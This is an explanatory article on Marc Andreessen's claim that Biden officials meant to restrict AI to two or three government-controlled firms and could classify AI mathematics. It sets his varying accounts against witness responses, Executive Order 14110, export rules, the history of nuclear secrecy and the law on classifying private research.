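# Andreessen's claim that Biden officials planned to restrict AI to a few firms

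## What Andreessen said, and how the account varied

In late 2024 the American investor Marc Andreessen said that Biden administration officials had told him they intended to allow only two or three AI companies, under government control. He said they had also told him they could classify the mathematics of AI as a state secret, as the government had classified areas of physics during the Cold War. Andreessen says he heard both claims at meetings in Washington in May 2024. He named none of the officials, and no record of the meetings has come to light, so both claims rest on the testimony of Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who went with him.

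Andreessen made his name in the 1990s as co-creator of Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founder of Netscape, which AOL bought in 1999 for $4.2 billion, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He and Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will grow very large, as Airbnb and Coinbase did. Its AI holdings in 2024 included xAI, Elon Musk's AI company; Mistral, a French developer; and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. The firm now manages $90 billion, according to Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026) in *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*. A limit of two or three AI companies would have shut out nearly every AI startup a16z could hope to fund. Andreessen therefore had good reason to fear such a plan,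 but also a motive to describe it in alarming terms. His interests were mixed, though, because he has sat for years on the board of Meta, which could reasonably have expected to be one of the companies allowed to remain.

Andreessen backed Democrats for most of his career: Bill Clinton in 1996, Al Gore, John Kerry, Barack Obama in 2008 and Hillary Clinton in 2016. In July 2024 he and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump, and Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to political committees supporting him. By the time he told the story on Bari Weiss's podcast that December, he was, by his own account, spending half his time helping the incoming president (Pringle 2024, *Marc Andreessen says half of his time goes to helping Trump*). He now sits on the President's council of advisers on science and technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*.

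A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and is usually very expensive to train. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs in order to run it. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight" (Andreessen tends to call this "open-source AI"). Because training costs so much, a reasonable person might expect few companies to build frontier models. But weights are easy to copy, so a government that wanted to keep AI in few hands would have to do something about their publication. Running a model is mostly linear algebra, the multiplication of large tables of numbers that undergraduates learn, so opponents of regulation often argue that restricting AI means restricting mathematics.

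### From a forecast to a plan

The earliest version of the account came before the election, in *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), an episode of their own podcast dated 16 July 2024. They explained their endorsement as a defence of what they call Little Tech, the startups whose interests they set against those of the large technology companies. Eleven days earlier, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) had named bad government policy as the greatest threat to these startups.

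On the podcast, Horowitz complained about the thinking he had met in "the inner core of the White House", where people believed they knew that startups would not matter and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), an article hostile to both Horowitz and Andreessen, quotes the passage at length. As Horowitz put it, the belief was a forecast of what companies would be able to do, and it left open what the government would let them do. His rebuttal fits that reading. He said the officials had apparently never heard of distillation, a technique that trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another, so that a poorer developer can get some of the benefit of a richer one's work. That is a fair reply to somebody who thinks small firms cannot keep up, but it would be an odd reply to somebody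 who had just announced that small firms would be forbidden.

Andreessen was harsher in the same episode, saying that Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel like that of the oil exporters. Fortune (2024) quotes him as then asking, "Is this ignorance or is this malevolence?" By his later account, officials had told him in person two months earlier that they were doing it on purpose. He may have meant the question rhetorically, and the press quotes only a small part of the 90-minute recording. But discretion does not explain the difference between the two accounts well, since he repeated the more startling remark about classified physics in the same conversation.

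When Andreessen appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast on 26 November, he described a plan as well as a forecast. He called the spring meetings the most alarming he had ever attended, and said officials had been "taking us through their plans". In the fullest write-up, Legal Insurrection's *Tech Billionaire Tells Joe Rogan the Govt. Plan ‘to Control AI’*, he recounts officials saying of startups that "there's just no way that they can succeed", and then that "there's no way that we're going to permit that to happen". The first statement could be a judgement about money and scale, but the second is a prohibition. He ended with the most widely repeated line, that there would be "two or three companies and we're just gonna control them". A second write-up, by Inside Analysis, has slightly different wording throughout but agrees on everything of substance.

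Rogan asked what one does after a meeting like that, and Andreessen answered that one endorses Donald Trump. Power Line (2024) and Legal Insurrection word the answer slightly differently. It simplified the history, since in July Andreessen had said he was "tipped" by a Treasury proposal to tax unrealised capital gains, the profits on assets that the owner has not sold, at 25 per cent for people worth more than $100 million. He called that the final straw, "on top of everything else". Later in the Rogan episode, according to the transcript in Speak AI's *#2234*, he also cited debanking, the closing of founders' bank accounts under what he said was government pressure. These motives are compatible, but he gave the AI meetings more weight in the winter than he had in the summer.

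Andreessen described the arrangement most plainly in December, on Weiss's podcast *Honestly*. In his account, AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" (quoted in MRC Free Speech America, 2026), and the government would wrap those companies up and protect them. He said in passing that he was paraphrasing part of this. He also told Weiss that officials had advised against funding AI startups, which is advice for investors, whereas the advice in the Rogan version ("don't even start startups") was for founders. Weiss edits The Free Press, which disclosed that Andreessen and his wife had been small early investors in it.

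In January 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat pressed Andreessen harder than the podcasters had. Douthat suggested that the Biden administration would say it wanted America to lead the world in AI while keeping dangerous technology from its enemies. Andreessen laughed and said that this would have been great compared with what he got. The long excerpt in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* is his most detailed account. In it, he says that he and Horowitz went to Washington in May 2024, failed to see Biden, and explained their worries about AI to "very senior people in the White House". He says the officials replied that AI would be "a function of two or three large companies", which the government would "directly regulate and control", that there would be no startups, and that people would no longer be able to write code and release it on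 the internet.

Andreessen told Rogan that officials were presenting plans, but he told Douthat that they were answering a complaint. The Douthat version is weaker evidence of a settled programme, because people overstate things when challenged. In that version, however, the officials also called this the national agenda and promised to carry it into a second term, which is as close as any of his accounts comes to a statement of policy. He mixed the account with his own inference, saying that he and Horowitz expected the administration to treat AI as it had treated cryptocurrency.

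### Four assertions that run together

Retellings usually treat all this as a single revelation. It contains at least four assertions, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

- Few firms will be able to compete at the frontier, because of the cost.
- The government will permit only a few firms, and will control them.
- Investors and founders should not bother with AI startups.
- The government could classify the mathematics of AI.

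An official who believed only that frontier models were becoming too expensive for newcomers might well tell two venture capitalists to invest elsewhere. If put bluntly to people who already feared the government's intentions, that advice could sound like a threat. This is conjecture about how the story might have grown, and nobody who was in the room has confirmed it. Because of this possibility, the second item on the list, the few-firms claim itself, needs its own evidence. In the table, a dash means that the published quotations from that telling do not include the assertion.

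| Telling | Few firms will be able to compete | Government will permit only a few | Startups are pointless | Mathematics could be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a16z podcast, July 2024 | Yes, as the White House's belief | Andreessen suspects a cartel but asks whether it is deliberate | Officials think startups unimportant | Yes, "verbatim" |
| Rogan, November 2024 | Yes: startups cannot succeed | Yes | Yes: do not start them | – |
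| Weiss, December 2024 | Unclear | Yes, partly in paraphrase | Yes: do not fund them | Yes, "literally" |
| Douthat, January 2025 | – | Yes | Goes further: there will be none | Yes, if the need arises |
| Horowitz, February 2026 | – | – | – | Yes: "we can do that" |

Andreessen did not state outright until November, after the election, that Biden officials intended to restrict AI to a few firms. Every version of that claim comes from him. Horowitz made the forecast.

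### The remark about physics

The classification claim is better documented. Andreessen had already made it in the July podcast, about two months after the meetings and four months before Rogan, so he did not invent it for the winter's interviews. He was explaining his endorsement of Trump at the time, however, so the early date does not rule out a political motive. According to Fortune's report, he and Horowitz had told the administration that regulating AI as a technology, rather than according to its uses, might end in banning kinds of higher mathematics. Andreessen said the reply, which he called "verbatim", was that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and the research had vanished. It was "absolutely capable of doing that again" and would classify "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". Andreessen added that he could not tolerate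 the idea of linear algebra becoming a state secret.

On Weiss's show, Andreessen introduced the same remark with "literally". About six weeks later, he gave Douthat a shorter, more guarded version, in which the officials said that entire areas of physics had been classified in the Cold War and that "If we need to do that for math or A.I. going forward", the government would do it too. This version left out the vanished research and the bad directions. At most one version can be verbatim, and nobody has produced a note made at the time to show which. People ordinarily remember the gist of a shocking remark and rebuild the wording each time, and both versions say that the government had classified areas of physics and could do the same to AI.

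Horowitz has since given his own version in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026). Asked about plans to classify progress in AI, he recounted telling the official that AI is at bottom mathematics, so regulating models means outlawing some mathematics, or too much of it. He says the official stunned him by answering, "Yes, we can do that," and adding that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of that work was still secret.

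Horowitz tells the story in his own way, which lends Andreessen's account some support, though less than an independent witness would. The two men are partners, they had told the story together in 2024, and by February 2026 Horowitz had had nearly two years to hear it repeated. His version is also the mildest, since "we can" is only a claim about power. Andreessen's July wording moves from "capable" to "will", which largely turns a boast about what the law allows into a threat to use it.

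In all three of the fuller versions, but not in the shorter retellings, the investors brought up mathematics. In the July account, they warned that regulation might reach it. Andreessen told Douthat that he had asked how anyone could control open-source AI when it was "just math and code on the internet", and in Horowitz's version, Horowitz made the argument himself. The official's reported reply, that the government had done it before, may have disclosed an intention, but it may equally have been an attempt to win the argument. The testimony is stronger evidence that the remark was a retort than that a plan existed.

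### Who was speaking

What Andreessen left out matters more than the shifts in wording. He did not say which official spoke, or whether the same person made the remarks about two or three companies and about physics. He attributes the remarks to "they", while Horowitz attributes the one about physics to one man. That remark carries much less weight if a single adviser made it during a heated argument than if a group of senior staff had agreed on it beforehand.

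In the July podcast, the founders said they had met Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients; his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan; and his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, "and so forth". They had tried to see Biden and failed. The list was open-ended, and they did not attribute either claim to anyone on it or say in that passage which of these people they had met in May, so picking one of the three as the source would be guesswork.

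He also didn't say which two or three companies the officials had in mind, what law would have kept the others out, or how many meetings there were. Those omissions make the claim hard to check directly. A permanent limit on the number of AI companies would have needed some legal instrument, and an official who had really worked out such a plan would probably have mentioned one.

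## Whether officials planned to limit AI to two or three firms

Two former officials and the head of OpenAI have publicly responded to Andreessen's account. None of them supports his claim that officials planned to limit AI to a few firms, but they cannot rule it out, because each can speak only about the conversations he took part in.

### What the witnesses could know

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, is one of the officials a16z says it met. He gave a phone interview to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column in January 2025, with three days left in office. In the column's paraphrase, the conversation he recalled had a very different tone from Andreessen's account. Sullivan said Andreessen had urged him to think about more than the dangers of AI, because a national security adviser should also care whether the world's AI applications run on American technology or another country's.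 Sullivan thought this was "a very fair point".

This falls well short of a denial. Sullivan gave no date for the conversation he remembered, so it may not have been one of the May 2024 meetings. By then a16z had been lobbying the White House for months, and one of its co-founders was already meeting officials there on behalf of startups in early 2024, according to Axios (2024). Sullivan also did not tell Axios what anyone had said to Andreessen about startups. His account is useful mainly because he would almost certainly have seen a plan to put AI under government control, and he described a civil conversation about exports.

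Ben Buchanan, who became the White House special adviser on AI in June 2023, worked full-time on the subject of the May meetings. In March 2025 Ezra Klein asked him about Andreessen's account on Klein's *New York Times* podcast. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and that Andreessen had raised worries about startups and competition. He cited the administration's record, including the passages on competition in Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on AI, but did not address the alleged remarks one by one. He also said that the economics of ever larger models were pushing the industry towards big companies, and that the administration had in many respects pushed the other way.

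Buchanan has an interest in defending a policy he helped write, and citing the record conveniently lets him avoid discussing a private conversation. But he also admitted that he, the official in charge of the subject, expected AI to concentrate in large firms, which fits part of Andreessen's story. He presented this concentration as a problem the government was trying to reduce.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, disputed the claim on Bari Weiss's podcast in December 2024, shortly after Andreessen had appeared on it. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* quotes him as saying, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." Altman said that OpenAI and other companies had met with the administration, but that nobody had ever proposed letting only a few companies build AI on condition that they obeyed. He doubted that the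 administration was competent enough to try.

Altman was describing his own meetings, and nothing suggests that he attended Andreessen's. Still, if officials had picked two or three companies, OpenAI would surely have been among them, and officials would have had to tell it eventually, so his denial has some value as evidence. But he would also have had a motive to deny such a plan, since no chief executive would want to admit that the government had offered his company protection from competitors. In the same interview he said that safety rules for the most powerful systems "should only affect OpenAI and a small handful of others". He meant this to reassure startups, but it shows how readily people in the industry assumed that only a few firms would build such systems.

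No one else who was present, including Horowitz, has publicly said that officials refused to permit other companies. MRC Free Speech America reported that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote "True" above a clip of the Weiss interview in March 2026, but Sacks was a private investor in May 2024 and there is no sign that he attended. Anne Neuberger might know more. She was Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technologies, worked on the executive order, and has since joined a16z as a partner. In Axios' *Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs* (2026), she acknowledged the firm's rift with Biden and implied that the order had focused almost entirely on AI's risks rather than its benefits, but the article includes no comment from her on the May meetings.

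No fact-checking organisation appears to have examined the few-firms claim. The closest is a TechCrunch news report, *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration*, which acknowledged that nobody knew whom Andreessen had met or how they would remember the meetings. It compared his account with published policy and found the policy "less drastic". It also pointed out that he had published a manifesto against AI regulation in June 2023, nearly a year before the meetings, so he did not arrive with an open mind. The conservative blogger at Power Line, though sympathetic, watched the full Rogan interview and still found it unclear who had spoken for the administration, or whether anyone had laid out a plan.

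### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to require some developers to tell the government about their plans for training very large models, the steps they took to protect the weights, and the results of their safety tests. TechCrunch described the order as a set of voluntary commitments, but those were a separate arrangement that the White House began in July 2023.

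The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications. (A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.) A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as six times its number of weights times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. For a model of a size that a startup might well train, with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, this gives

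6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations,

or less than a thousandth of the threshold. The startup would have to make the training run about 1,200 times larger before it owed the government a report. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model of the summer of 2024, came to only about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the way.

A single training run at the threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million in chip rental. This assumes that one of Nvidia's H100 chips does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, so that the run takes roughly 70 million chip-hours, and that a chip rents for $2 an hour. A few heavily funded newcomers could spend that much, including xAI, in which a16z held a stake, but nearly all startups could not.

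Companies above the threshold had to report but did not need a licence, and the order did not limit how many companies could exceed it. Reporting would have added some legal costs to a nine-figure bill, but it is hard to see how else it could have kept anyone out of the market. Andreessen's side can fairly answer that the order required the Commerce Department to update the technical criteria regularly, so a later government could have lowered the threshold, and that a licensing authority would first need a register of large developers. Both points concern what might have followed, which was never tested because Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts.

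### Competition and open weights

The order also directed federal agencies to promote competition in AI, to watch for concentrated control of chips, computing power and data, and to stop dominant firms from disadvantaging their rivals. An administration that wanted to limit AI to a few firms would have had little reason to include these instructions, though governments often include such language and then don't act on it.

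Federal competition authorities were scrutinizing the firms that a protected group of two or three would have had to include or depend on. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about investments and partnerships between the large cloud companies and AI developers. That June, a few weeks after Andreessen's meetings, the press reported that the Commission and the Justice Department had divided up further antitrust inquiries, with the Justice Department taking Nvidia and the Commission taking Microsoft and OpenAI. The Commission is an independent agency, so its conduct is weaker evidence of the White House's intentions than the president's own orders. But Biden had chosen its chair, Lina Khan, because she wanted tougher antitrust enforcement.

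The National Science Foundation opened a shared computing pilot, the National AI Research Resource, in the same month as the Commission's inquiry. The order had called for the resource, which gave researchers access to computers, data and models that government agencies and private companies contributed. The pilot is weaker evidence than the antitrust work because it was small and served mainly universities, and a government could support academic research while keeping commercial rivals out of the market. Still, its stated purpose was to spread access to AI beyond the best-funded companies.

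Policy on open weights is the best test of the claim, because two or three companies could not control AI while others were free to publish capable models. Andreessen told Ross Douthat that the officials had said the days of releasing code on the internet were over. In May 2024 the government had not decided whether to restrict open weights. The executive order had asked the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models, and the department had finished collecting public comments in March. It had not yet reported, so anyone who told Andreessen that restrictions were possible was correct.

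The department published its answer on 30 July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the most capable open models and prepare to act if the risks grew. If an official told a16z in May that open release was finished, that official was either wrong about what the department would recommend or describing a plan the department did not share.

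### The last months of the administration

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that mainly aimed to get the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the technology faster. In a 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan described it as a set of instructions to agencies that were behind in adopting AI even though America led at the frontier. He said the Trump administration had not discarded it. The memorandum also directed the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It treated the leading laboratories as national assets to protect from foreign spies and did not direct anyone to reduce their number.

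The export rule of January 2025 came closer to the kind of control Andreessen described. The Commerce Department divided countries into groups and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. For the first time, it also required a licence to send the weights of some models abroad. This requirement applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except those weaker than the best open-weight models. Open-weight models were exempt. An American startup could still train any model it could afford and publish the weights.

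The rule governed where chips and model weights could go, and it did not limit the number of American developers. It did bring the weights of the most advanced private models under federal export law, and such a rule could help large companies indirectly, since they can better afford lawyers and compliance work. The administration issued it after losing the election, so it is weak evidence of what Biden's officials would have done with four more years. In May 2025, before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) lists it among the Biden measures that Trump rescinded.

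### The evidence on Andreessen's side

Andreessen had more reason for alarm than this record first suggests. The Biden White House dealt with AI largely through a small group of companies. In May 2023 it invited the heads of four of them, Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, to discuss the technology's risks. That July it obtained its first voluntary commitments from seven companies. By about mid-2024 the number had grown to 15, including some startups, according to an interview with Buchanan carried by Audioboom. In April 2024, just before the May meetings, the Department of Homeland Security appointed a 22-member board to advise it on AI. The board included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. In August the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their new models.

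People in Washington were also discussing licensing, although the administration never proposed it. In May 2023, Altman recommended to the Senate that a new agency license the most capable models, and that September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing system. Such a system would have been the obvious legal way to limit the number of firms, so an investor in startups could reasonably worry that the head of the leading company was asking for one.

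Some Republicans suspected that the large developers were shaping policy from the inside. The Washington Examiner obtained documents showing that the government borrowed Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre to work at the White House and reimbursed the university for his salary. The centre drew nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained that such arrangements let large AI companies advance "their own anti-competitive agenda". Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff. The documents give reasonable grounds for worry that a company's allies could have influenced policy, but they contain no proposal to limit the number of companies. The Examiner also noted that donors often support people who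 already agree with them.

Sullivan's remarks are probably the best public evidence for Andreessen's claim. In the Axios interview, he said that so much capability in private hands would require "a new model of relationship" between government and the companies, which might mean regulation and some government support, or "something more ambitious than that". Later in 2025, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recommended preparing rules for Congress or the president to use when needed as the technology developed. So one of the most senior officials a16z met expected government and the leading developers to grow much closer, and wanted to keep strong measures in reserve. On the same podcast, however, he listed the concentration of wealth and power in a few hands among the main economic risks of AI. It would be strange for him to have planned an outcome he warned about, though officials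 sometimes accept a risk to competition for the sake of security.

### How a forecast could be heard as a plan

The testimony and the public record are easiest to reconcile if officials made a prediction that Andreessen took as a decision, though this is an inference. An official might have told the two investors that training costs were rising so fast that only a few companies could stay at the frontier, that the government would have to supervise those companies closely because their models might become dangerous, and that money put into new competitors would probably be lost. Biden's officials said or did similar things in public, and a startup investor who heard all three statements could come away with nearly everything in Andreessen's account: two or three companies, government control, and advice to stay away.

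The public record offers no support for the part of Andreessen's account in which officials refuse permission. In his telling on Rogan's show, as the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes it, the refusal comes immediately after the forecast. A listener who already expected hostility could easily have conflated the two, particularly when retelling the conversation six months later. Horowitz's complaint in July concerned only the forecast, which is consistent with this reading.

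There are good reasons to question this explanation. Andreessen and Horowitz have spent decades listening to people describe markets, and they know the difference between a founder who will fail and one whom the law will stop. Andreessen also attributes specific words about permission to the officials, and says they promised to carry the agenda into a second term. If he remembers those words correctly, he did not mishear a forecast. Even then, a White House adviser may have been boasting, or arguing for a policy that his colleagues had not accepted. In that case, Andreessen would be honestly reporting a threat, but his account would not show that the administration had adopted a plan.

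Public policy cannot settle which of these possibilities is true, because it shows what the government did, and Andreessen's claim is about what people said in private. A plan for a second term need not have appeared in first-term policy. But a plan to confine a whole industry to a few companies would have needed lawyers, a draft bill or order, and the cooperation of agencies whose policies were moving in the opposite direction that summer. Work on that scale usually leaves documents, or at least an official who objected, and neither has surfaced in the more than two years since the meetings. Some documents may not yet be available, because the Presidential Records Act does not let the public request Biden White House records until January 2030.

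## Whether the mathematics of AI could be classified like nuclear physics

Andreessen and Horowitz say officials told them that the government had classified whole areas of physics, so it could do the same to AI. The historical claim is largely right, although no branch of physics vanished. The government can classify AI work that it owns, pays for or controls, but no existing law would let officials classify mathematics that private researchers have already published.

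### What the government kept secret about physics

Scientists themselves began the secrecy around nuclear research. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, and within months physicists saw that a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, feared that Germany would build one first and asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to hold back their results. His attempt failed in 1939, but in June 1940 American physicists set up a committee to read fission papers before publication and withhold the sensitive ones. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and relied on heavy water instead, but never obtained enough of it, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*.

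The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. In 1942 he noticed that American and British journals no longer carried anything on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. The episode appears in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a long and mostly critical report on federal secrecy over private research.

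After the war, the government still kept even the basic physical properties of the heavy elements secret. The first draft of the law on atomic energy would have freed basic science and restricted only the techniques for applying it. Congress dropped that distinction, partly because of news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The historian Alex Wellerstein says that General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, leaked the news while the committee was working on the bill (Wellerstein's book is reviewed in Wilson 2021, *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*).

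The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document.

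The restrictions briefly covered mathematics too. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, wrote in a study for the House Committee on Government Operations that the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge, lifted its restrictions on mathematics only in August 1948. It also freed most physical and biological research that did not involve fission, weapons or elements heavier than thorium. Open work on uranium, plutonium and reactors remained effectively impossible. An official who said the government had classified entire areas of physics could cite these years in support.

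The government then relaxed this secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave companies access to reactor secrets and made it easier to declassify information. Information could now be released if doing so posed no "undue risk", whereas the old law had forbidden any release that would harm national security at all. American scientists presented a great deal of reactor physics at a conference in Geneva in 1955, and in 1958 the government declassified research on fusion reactors that hold hot gas in place with magnets.

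Laser fusion research took much longer to declassify, because compressing a fuel pellet with lasers has something in common with setting off a hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department released most of its classified research on the subject only in the openness campaign of 1993 to 1997 (Secrecy News, 2021). But the government did not close the whole field. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that the physicists who wrote the classification guide for laser fusion wanted the science to develop openly, except for the details that bore on weapons.

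Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, are the nearest parallel to what the two investors feared. In the 1960s the Commission asked four private companies to stop researching them, and Quist reports that they did. So the government has shut private firms out of a promising technology. But the centrifuge was a machine for making bomb material, and the physics of rotating gases stayed in textbooks. Andreessen exaggerated in July 2024 when he described the research as vanishing, because the government generally continued the work it classified.

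Wellerstein doubts that this secrecy did much to decide which countries got the bomb, because secret information is of little use without factories, money and practical skill. He makes an exception for technologies such as computer viruses, where the code is the finished product. He was not discussing AI, but model weights are more like a virus than a bomb, because anyone with suitable computers can run them. A government therefore has a stronger practical reason to keep weights secret than it had for many nuclear facts, but the damage from a leak would also be harder to contain.

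### What existing law would reach in AI

Most government secrets are classified under a presidential order. The one in force in May 2024, Barack Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009, allowed officials to classify information only if the government owned, produced, commissioned or controlled it. It also barred them from classifying basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. Jimmy Carter's 1978 order had stated the limit on private work more directly, barring officials from classifying the results of non-government research unless those results drew on classified information or the government had acquired a proprietary interest in them.

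Under such an order, the government can classify a model it builds for a spy agency, or a training method it pays a company to develop under a secret contract. It can also classify its own tests. According to Techdirt, the White House now uses a secret benchmark to test the hacking abilities of new models that developers submit voluntarily. The government cannot classify a startup's research just by declaring it secret. Its power would grow if a few companies did most of their frontier work under government contract, so the classification claim would be more worrying if the few-firms claim were also true.

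Restricted Data can include private research, but only on nuclear subjects. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that if a model's published weights contained instructions for a nuclear weapon that users could extract, the weights themselves might be born secret. If a company kept its weights private, it could filter the model's answers, and then perhaps only the answers would count as Restricted Data. No court has considered the theory, and the criminal provisions require an intent to injure the United States or a reason to expect injury. At most, the theory would restrict a model that had learned nuclear secrets, and other developers could still use the same mathematics.

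The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is broader. If the head of a defence agency believes that publishing an invention would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the inventor has never worked for the government. In the 40 years to 1980, the main military patent board requested more than 41,000 such orders, and the House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. Inventors may claim compensation, but the committee called that right "more illusory than real".

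However, this power depends on a patent application, so the agencies have no chance to object if a researcher publishes an idea without applying for a patent. American law also does not allow patents on abstract formulas, though it may allow them on software that uses those formulas.

Export controls apply whether or not anyone seeks a patent. They restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, and the Commerce Department also counts showing it to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. That would heavily burden AI laboratories, which employ many foreigners. But the department's rules exempt published information. They also exempt fundamental research, including research in mathematics, if researchers ordinarily publish such results and have not agreed to keep them secret. These exemptions don't cover a company's private training method, and the short-lived rule of January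 2025 would have covered the weights of some closed models.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) looked for a power to classify private AI research and found none. They also concluded that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act, the basis for Biden's reporting rule, to secure supplies rather than to suppress research. Their conclusion is more credible because they want the government to have this power. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI.

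### The attention formula

The formula at the centre of today's language models shows where these powers run out. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design on which nearly all such models build:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each word in a text, the model calculates three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value, and stacks them into the tables Q, K and V. Multiplying one word's query by another word's key gives a score for how relevant the second word is to the first. The model divides the scores by the square root of d, the number of entries in each key, to stop them growing too large. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to one, which the model uses to average the values.

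Suppose d is 4 and a word's scores for two other words are 4 and 2. Dividing by 2 gives 2 and 1, and softmax turns these into

e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and e¹ / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.27.

The result is 73 per cent of the first word's value plus 27 per cent of the second's. An undergraduate could do the calculation by hand, and the formula now appears in textbooks, lecture notes and free software worldwide.

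None of the four powers could make the formula secret again. The government never owned it, it has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and export law exempts it as published work. A patent secrecy order was conceivable for about three weeks, between Google's first patent application on the design in May 2017 and the paper's publication. But someone at a defence agency would have had to recognise the military importance of a design presented mainly as a better way to translate German and French.

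Unlike published mathematics, an unpublished training method can still be kept secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, its design and how the company had trained it. OpenAI kept these details secret without classification, and officials could have helped it guard them or bargained for control through a contract. Weights are also easy to withhold until someone releases them, but a thief could carry them on one portable drive. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 800 gigabytes.

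### When officials tried to restrict mathematics

Cryptography, the study of codes, is a closer precedent than nuclear physics because it is mathematics. In the 1970s university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods, which alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that breaks foreign codes. The House Committee on Government Operations summed up the NSA's attitude as "The less published in public cryptography, the better". In April 1978 the NSA obtained a secrecy order against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The government lifted the order within months, after protests.

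A month after the order, Justice Department lawyers advised that the export rules on cryptography raised First Amendment problems when applied to researchers' ideas. The NSA resorted to asking academics to submit papers voluntarily. Martin Hellman of Stanford, a co-inventor of public-key encryption, argued that America had the most to lose from weak codes because it was the most computerised country. Researchers in his field continued to publish, and their methods now protect ordinary internet traffic.

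Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985 in response to broader worries about research reaching the Soviet Union. Its policy was that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government should classify it rather than impose vaguer restrictions. The directive gives some support to both sides of the argument with Andreessen, because its default is openness but it makes classification the proper tool for exceptions. It does not cover companies' proprietary research, and a later president could withdraw it.

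Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court in the 1990s. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department had told him he needed an arms-export licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer source code, the version that people write and read, is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* binds no other court. Since then, judges have often accepted that code can be speech while letting the government regulate what the code does.

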